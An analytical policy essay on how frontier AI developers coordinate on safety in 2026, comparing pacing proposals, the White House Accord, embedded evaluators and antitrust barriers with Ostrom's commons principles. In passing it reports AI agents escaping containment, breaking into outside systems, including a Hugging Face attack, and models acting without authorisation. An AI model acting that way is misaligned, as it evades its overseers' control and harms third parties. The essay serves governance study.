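A company that cannot contain its own agents has strong private reasons to stop and fix the problem, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to sacrifice anything for the group. It does show that OpenAI could bear a short delay. By 11 September the company had launched the delayed model as GPT-6 Astra. Demand was so high that it had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had meanwhile told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

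### Nine hours in September

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research.

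Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but the other two required partners. Amodei also limited how far the second step could go, writing that Chinese projects would overtake American developers if the Americans slowed down by more than their lead.

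Elon Musk, whose company xAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, also reported that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

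Slowing down alone would have been good evidence of a developer's sincerity because, unlike posting on social media, it requires a sacrifice. But refusing to slow down would not have proved insincerity, since a developer in an assurance game does best to keep going until it trusts the others to do the same as it would. A developer can also consistently ask for a law while continuing to compete, just as the union members could skip meetings but vote for compulsory dues.

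Altman partly accepted the challenge. He said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and that it did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

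### The White House Accord

The next day the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that companies should set up.

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
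|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems |
| 2 | An internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and make sure the company acts on them |

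The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The outside auditor makes the Accord stricter on paper than the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme, whose members assessed themselves. But the Accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties. Amodei's second step was meant to limit how fast a company may make its models more capable, and none of the four layers does this.

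Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks welcomed it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

The Accord may still change what a company expects of its rivals, because a developer that skips the outside audit now breaks a public promise. Participants in laboratory experiments often kept promises that nobody could enforce, though a developer has far more to gain by breaking one than they did.

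### The November delays

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said no security incident had prompted the delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that pretraining had moved from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before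 using it in research on more capable models. This period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay gives up nearly half of that lead, unless its rivals slow down too. The 14-day waiting period is a smaller sacrifice. For a company that trains such a model every three months, it takes up about 15% of the cycle, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

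OpenAI replied within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two wanted shared standards so that cautious companies would not lose ground to faster ones. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, but these scores are hard to compare between companies. They did not specify a first threshold, an enforcer or a role for government.

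The table separates what companies did alone from what they did together.

| When (2026) | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | Stopped some training for two weeks and put the largest planned run on hold | OpenAI alone |
| From September | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic alone; OpenAI promised to follow |
| September | Paused training of its most capable models for safety reviews; held back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI alone |
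| 29 September | Accord on controls and audits, with regular meetings | Six companies together |
| November | Delayed pretraining, adopted the waiting period, paused general release of new advanced models | Anthropic alone |

Each step that slowed anything was one company's own decision, and the joint step concerned controls and audits. The individual decisions contradict the July claim that nobody would slow down alone, but no developer has yet bound itself to a common pace. The documented delays come mainly from two companies. Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, and Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay, but endorsing an essay requires much less sacrifice than delaying a model.

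The delays have also been short. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it held back in September. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second in the world, behind Anthropic's newest model.

### Rewards for the careful

Since no law required these steps, Olson would look for rewards that reach individual companies. Amodei's best example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a selective incentive, because only a company that has the practice can attract people with it. It could be powerful because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

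The evidence is one executive's account of his own success, and it includes no count of practices or companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspected that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Recruitment also rewards only practices that candidates can see and approve of, and the standard they ask for may be too low. Mowshowitz thought that even Anthropic's standard was too low, and pointed out that the company induces others to race by racing to stay ahead.

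Amodei said a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers, but the rush to use Astra weeks after its maker disclosed a serious safety failure suggests that many care more about what a model can do than about safety.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and still raised $81 billion in the largest flotation on record, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have valued its caution or expected large profits. Altman postponed OpenAI's flotation, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He evidently did not expect public shareholders to reward delays for safety.

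Liability is a penalty that closely fits Olson's definition of a selective incentive, since a court can make a careless company pay without penalizing a careful one. Amodei argued that a new safety law should not weaken liability. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters.

### Whose interest does a slowdown serve?

Others besides Sacks suspected a commercial motive. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's June call for a way to pause was genuine. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued more carefully that Amodei's worry was sincere but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf argued that Anthropic was winning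 the race and that all its proposals would benefit it. He said the government would require every competitor to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had.

A common speed limit tends to preserve the existing order, because the leader stays in front if everyone slows down equally, and a small developer may struggle to pay for audits that a large one can afford. The big companies also had a shared reason to look responsible in September, when members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Preventing a harsher law is a collective good for the industry, even if it does nothing for safety.

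Musk and Altman supported the plan, although a rule that froze Anthropic's lead would hurt them. Their support is evidence against the charge that the plan served only Anthropic, but not against the broader charge that it served large developers at the expense of small ones.

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October someone leaked a bill it had drafted, which would have overridden many state AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill was not clearly better than no bill. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Those terms would expose Anthropic to more regulation and liability, which is hard to explain as self-interest. But he published them after criticism of the draft, and an essay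 commits the company to less than a bill does.

The six-week delay is better evidence, because a company that wanted only to preserve its lead would not slow down before its rivals did. But part of the benefit is private. Anthropic is using the time to protect model weights that competitors would like to steal, and it plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, as Deutscher reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026). Outsiders also cannot tell when pretraining would have started without the announcement, or how much of the six weeks the company will make up later.

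## Ostrom's principles compared with the arrangements among AI developers

Anthropic could end its six-week delay early without paying a fine, whereas Valencia's farmers answered to ditch-riders and a weekly court. AI developers now have some parts of an arrangement like Valencia's but lack others. The table shows where they stood on each of Ostrom's eight principles in early December 2026.

| Principle | What exists | What people propose | What is missing |
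|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Lists of signatories, different for each agreement | Thresholds that apply to every frontier model | Most Chinese and open-weight developers |
| 2. Rules that fit | Each company's own safety framework | Limits on pace tied to progress in safety | An agreed measure of capability |
| 3. Collective choice | Rules written by companies and the White House | A federal law | A regular role for the public |
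| 4. Monitoring | Outside assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI | Lasting, employee-like access everywhere | Evidence that rivals can check |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Bad publicity; fines under some state and EU laws | Legal force for the White House Accord | Steps between a rebuke and a ban |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Appeals to a board committee at OpenAI | Regular meetings between companies | A judge for disputes between companies |
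| 7. Recognition | Freedom to ask for new laws | An antitrust exemption, or official guidance | Assurance that joint pacing is legal |
| 8. Nested enterprises | State, federal and EU rules; steps towards a US–China hotline | A federal law that overrides the states | Agreement on which level decides what |

### Which developers belong

Sixteen companies made the Seoul promises, including Zhipu AI of China. Six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon and Microsoft but not xAI. Six signed the Accord, including xAI and Nvidia but not Amazon or Microsoft. No Chinese company belongs to the forum or signed the Accord.

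Mawelle's fishers took fair turns using the nets already on the beach but could not keep out new ones. American developers who agreed to slow down would likewise be unable to keep out new competitors. Several Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the model or supervise its users, so a rule that binds companies does not control every copy of their models.

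A company can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025. Distillation lets outsiders share in progress that others paid for, but a company that relies on it slows down when the developers it copies do. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leaders halve their pace for a year. If all the follower's progress comes from its own research, it catches up. If half comes from copying, and that half slows too, it is still three months behind. How far American developers can slow down without losing their lead therefore depends partly on how much their followers copy, which is hard to measure.

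### Who writes the rules

The pumpers in the Raymond Basin could all cut their pumping by the same percentage because a state agency had measured their use in acre-feet. AI developers have no comparable unit. Computing power is measurable, but a better training method can produce a more capable model with less of it. Benchmark scores stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. Without an accepted measure, each company can propose the measure that would restrict it least.

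The developers write most of their own rules. They drafted their own safety frameworks and agreed the Accord with the White House, on terms that Basu summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This is partly a strength under Ostrom's third principle, because people who help make a rule are more likely to follow it. But Valencia's farmers went short of water if their rules failed, whereas most of the people an AI disaster would hurt neither own nor work for an AI company.

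The public has had a small say in how models behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot. Nobody has given a similar group a say in how fast a company may build the next model. People depend on legislators for that, and the framework that the government agreed with large developers in August is private.

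### What embedded evaluators can see

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack, because the escape happened much earlier in development. Companies run new models internally long before they sell them. The danger depends on the model and on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can examine only from inside the company.

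METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its first findings from such access to Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. That is roughly 28 person-weeks of work, compared with about 40 for the nuclear institute's inspection of a single site.

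METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under the original Responsible Care programme, nobody was in a position to publish such a doubt about a chemical company.

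Readers cannot check the main estimate, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This makes monitoring among rivals difficult, because the details that would show a competitor how fast Anthropic is moving could also help that competitor catch up. Farmers in Valencia did not have this problem, because they could watch each other's gates without learning anything that would let them take more water.

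An evaluator who sees the details but reports only a conclusion can get round this, if rivals trust the evaluator and the evaluator can examine the right things. Bot Mutiny reported that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A rival deciding whether to slow down would particularly want to know that split.

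METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence as a criterion and rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, like a forest guard who takes no wages from the forest's users but can enter only with their permission. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

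OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work.

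The fourth assessor, the nonprofit Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI may also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though internal use was the main reason for embedding evaluators.

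Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

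Both companies do let evaluators disclose when redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. The right discourages companies from redacting too much, since readers who learn that evidence is missing may assume the worst, but it does not oblige companies to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

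### What a breach costs, and who settles disputes

In one small case, OpenAI's evaluator programme delivered less than the company's chief executive promised, and so far the consequence has been some critical articles. The Accord has no penalties, although the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The villages Ostrom studied had many steps between a penny fine and banishment. For AI developers, California can fine a large company up to $1 million for violating its 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. Neither law limits the pace of development. At the other extreme, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two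 models in June.

Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee is part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company. This process is a quick, local way to settle disputes, in line with Ostrom's sixth principle. But the committee belongs to one of the parties, whereas in Valencia the syndic of the canal concerned takes no part in the decision.

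The companies have no such procedure for disputes with one another. If Google believed that a new OpenAI model had crossed a threshold that both companies had accepted, it could complain in public or to the government. The regular meetings under the Accord might become a forum for such complaints, but rivals who meet to discuss restraining one another take legal risks.

### The right to organise and antitrust law

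Under Ostrom's seventh principle, outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 limits that right for competitors by forbidding agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement among rivals to fix prices or restrict output as illegal without considering whether it had any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

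The antitrust risk of joint safety work therefore ranges from fairly low to very high. Warning a rival about a security flaw takes nothing from customers, and agreeing on a common test resembles writing a technical standard. Agreeing to delay better models is much closer to Olson's example of firms restricting output to keep prices up.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies the same day, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.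 Eastman's *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026), an article on a conservative law blog, reports that they also allege the coordination began months earlier.

The subscribers have to show there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than similar behaviour by rivals, who may each have reached the same decision independently. Public endorsements on the same day suggest an agreement more than silence would. But the companies that later delayed models did so at different times and for different periods, which looks less like a common plan. The subscribers must also show that they suffered a loss even though new models kept appearing. No court appears to have ruled on these questions by early December.

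Even a doubtful case can discourage cooperation, because a successful plaintiff recovers three times the loss. If a slowdown made a subscription of 20 dollars a month worth 5% less for six months, each subscriber would lose 6 dollars. Ten million subscribers would lose 60 million dollars and could claim 180 million.

The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, and the law generally protects such requests. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to get such a waiver through Congress. Companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the administration dismissed the request, according to Law360's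 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Large developers with permission to set joint rules could create a moat, a barrier that keeps competitors out, by choosing rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". But a company that sincerely wanted a common pace would also ask for both, because passing a law takes time and talks could begin sooner.

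The companies still had no antitrust exemption in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of competition experts. Most opposed an exemption. Several wanted official guidance instead, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argued that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

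In a business review letter, the department tells companies what it plans to do, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

A 1978 Supreme Court decision creates a further problem for joint pacing. The court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The engineers said that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. Developers who defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

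Antitrust law therefore gives developers little excuse for not admitting evaluators or not warning rivals about flaws, and none for failing to slow down on their own. But it is a serious obstacle to an agreement among developers to limit the pace of their work. Congress could remove that obstacle by exempting such agreements, or by setting the limit itself so that companies would not need to agree with one another.

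### States, Brussels and Beijing

In the Los Angeles basins, each level of government had its own job. The governments that oversee AI developers have more overlapping roles and disagree more. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union regulates any developer that sells there. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. The proposal, listed as *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in the AGORA policy database, was not yet law when the database collected it in July.

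Overlap between regulators can be useful if one acts when another does not, or if states learn from one another's rules, as groundwater users in the Los Angeles basins did. It also means that a developer has to file several sets of reports. States could still experiment under a federal law that set minimum standards, but not under one that replaced their laws.

Nesting had the weakest support of Ostrom's principles in the comparison of 77 cases, but none of those cases was larger than a community. AI developers need it more, because no single government has power over all of them. Hawthorne kept overpumping until a court stopped it, and no court has similar power over both American and Chinese developers. The closest arrangement to a shared layer of governance is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China in September and which Amodei welcomed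 in a footnote. A hotline helps governments that already want to avoid an accident, as in an assurance game, but they cannot use it to check whether either side has slowed down.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a five-step design that combines several of these elements.

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
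2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet safety thresholds.

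The third step changes a developer's incentives. A company that finds a dangerous capability and pauses alone falls behind, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If everyone pauses, it keeps its place, but its rivals have to stop because of a discovery that was not theirs. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of one failure a year, and each failure brings a two-month pause. A developer would stop for an average of 12 days a year if it paused only for its own failures, and for an average of two months if it paused for everyone's and the pauses did not overlap. It will be tempted to claim that its own models are not "similar". Alaga and Schuett left that term for later research to define, and also left open what counts as failing.

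They described four versions, which differ in what holds developers to the scheme.

| | Who takes part | Who checks | What enforces a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Whoever chooses to | Mainly the developers | Public pressure | Low if each decides alone |
| **Joint agreement** | Signatories | Developers, or someone they appoint | Contract, if the agreement is binding | High |
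| **Shared auditor** | The auditor's clients | One outside body | Contracts with the auditor | Lower, but uncertain |
| **Law** | Everyone the law covers | A regulator | Fines and other penalties | Little |

The version with a shared auditor comes closest to Ostrom's account of monitoring. One body applies the same test to every company and can warn the other companies without revealing anyone's secrets. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become such an auditor if both allowed it to pass on warnings. Alaga and Schuett thought a third party might also avoid some antitrust concerns. Others would remain, because courts can find that rivals who coordinated through an intermediary made an illegal agreement.

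A law can require an unwilling company to use a shared auditor, at least within one country, but the auditor cannot require this itself. The nuclear institute combined the two, since a regulator backed its inspectors. For the joint agreement, developers could follow the West Basin's example and agree that it would bind nobody until companies with most of the frontier computing power had signed.

OpenAI's response to the escape of its agents in July 2026 resembled the second and fourth steps, but no arrangement required its rivals to examine or halt similar models. Anthropic and other developers whose models were later found to have broken into outside systems might have learned something by examining or halting those models.

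### AI as a commons, and agreements among rivals

Some writers who apply the language of the commons to AI mean that people should jointly own or govern AI systems or the data behind them. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth argued in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) that companies train models on shared material such as Wikipedia and open-source code, and may then degrade it, for instance by filling the web with poor text. They wanted companies to contribute to this material and the public to have a say in governing models. Ostrom's principles fit such a project fairly directly, because it has contributors, users and a shared resource that they can damage.

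Others who write about an AI commons mean that developers face a social dilemma over safety. Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni modelled compliance with ethical guidelines in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* and concluded that cooperation is most likely in small groups whose members give up little by cooperating and see a high risk of failure. Frontier developers are few, and many of their leaders fear a disaster, but pacing requires them to give up a lot. A well-run data commons would not solve this problem. An open-weight model that a community governs well may even make pacing harder, if it puts frontier capabilities beyond any developer's control.

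### Two situations that Ostrom excluded

In the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom excluded situations in which users could do major harm to outsiders from her study. She also excluded groups that could form a cartel and control enough of a market to affect the price. Frontier AI developers may fall into both categories, so her cases offer less guidance about them than the headings of her eight principles suggest.

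Letting users write the rules does not lead to enough caution when outsiders bear most of the harm, as the example of the five developers showed. The principle of keeping benefits proportional to costs, which worked well in irrigation, would have to cover people outside the group.

A cartel also needs clear membership, reliable monitoring and penalties for cheats. A 2006 review of cartel studies by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that new competitors and changing conditions were the biggest threats to cartels, ahead of cheating. Developers who agreed on a pace of development would face the same threats. Their agreement could follow all eight of Ostrom's principles and still mainly protect their profits, so a better test is what it restricts. Limits on particular dangerous capabilities, with published reasons, are easier to justify than a general agreement to release models later.

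Ostrom's villages could learn from failure, because a pasture that people overgrazed one summer could recover. An arrangement with a 10% chance of failing each year has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten years. A village can survive such a failure and write better rules, but people may not be able to recover from losing control of a very capable AI system. Developers would therefore need to prevent even the first of the most serious breaches, which is a reason to rely on checks before training and deployment rather than mild penalties afterwards.

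Good rules also took a long time to develop. The Raymond Basin's users waited six years for a study before they agreed on cuts, but the amount of water they could sustainably pump changed little in that time. METR estimates that in the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace. A sensible threshold for AI may therefore be out of date by the time companies finish negotiating and sign it.

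The social scientist Paul Stern, who had edited a book on the commons with Ostrom, considered similar difficulties in *Design principles for global commons* (2011). He noted that global resources and the risks of emerging technologies involve far more people than local resources do, that those who benefit are often not those at risk, and that learning by trial and error can be dangerous. He concluded that most of Ostrom's principles still applied but needed changes. In his view, monitors should answer to everyone with an interest in the outcome, including people who only bear the risk. Institutions should also invest in science, involve affected people in deciding what to study and what the results mean, and plan from the start to change their own rules.

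Stern's version would require more of AI developers than Ostrom's does. METR's work at Anthropic would satisfy it only in part, because the public saw the conclusions but not most of the best evidence. A law whose thresholds expired unless a regulator renewed them would address his point about change. Stern called his list provisional, and it lacks support like that which the comparison of 77 cases gave Ostrom's. Researchers have only one frontier AI industry to study, whereas they can compare dozens of fisheries that succeeded and failed.
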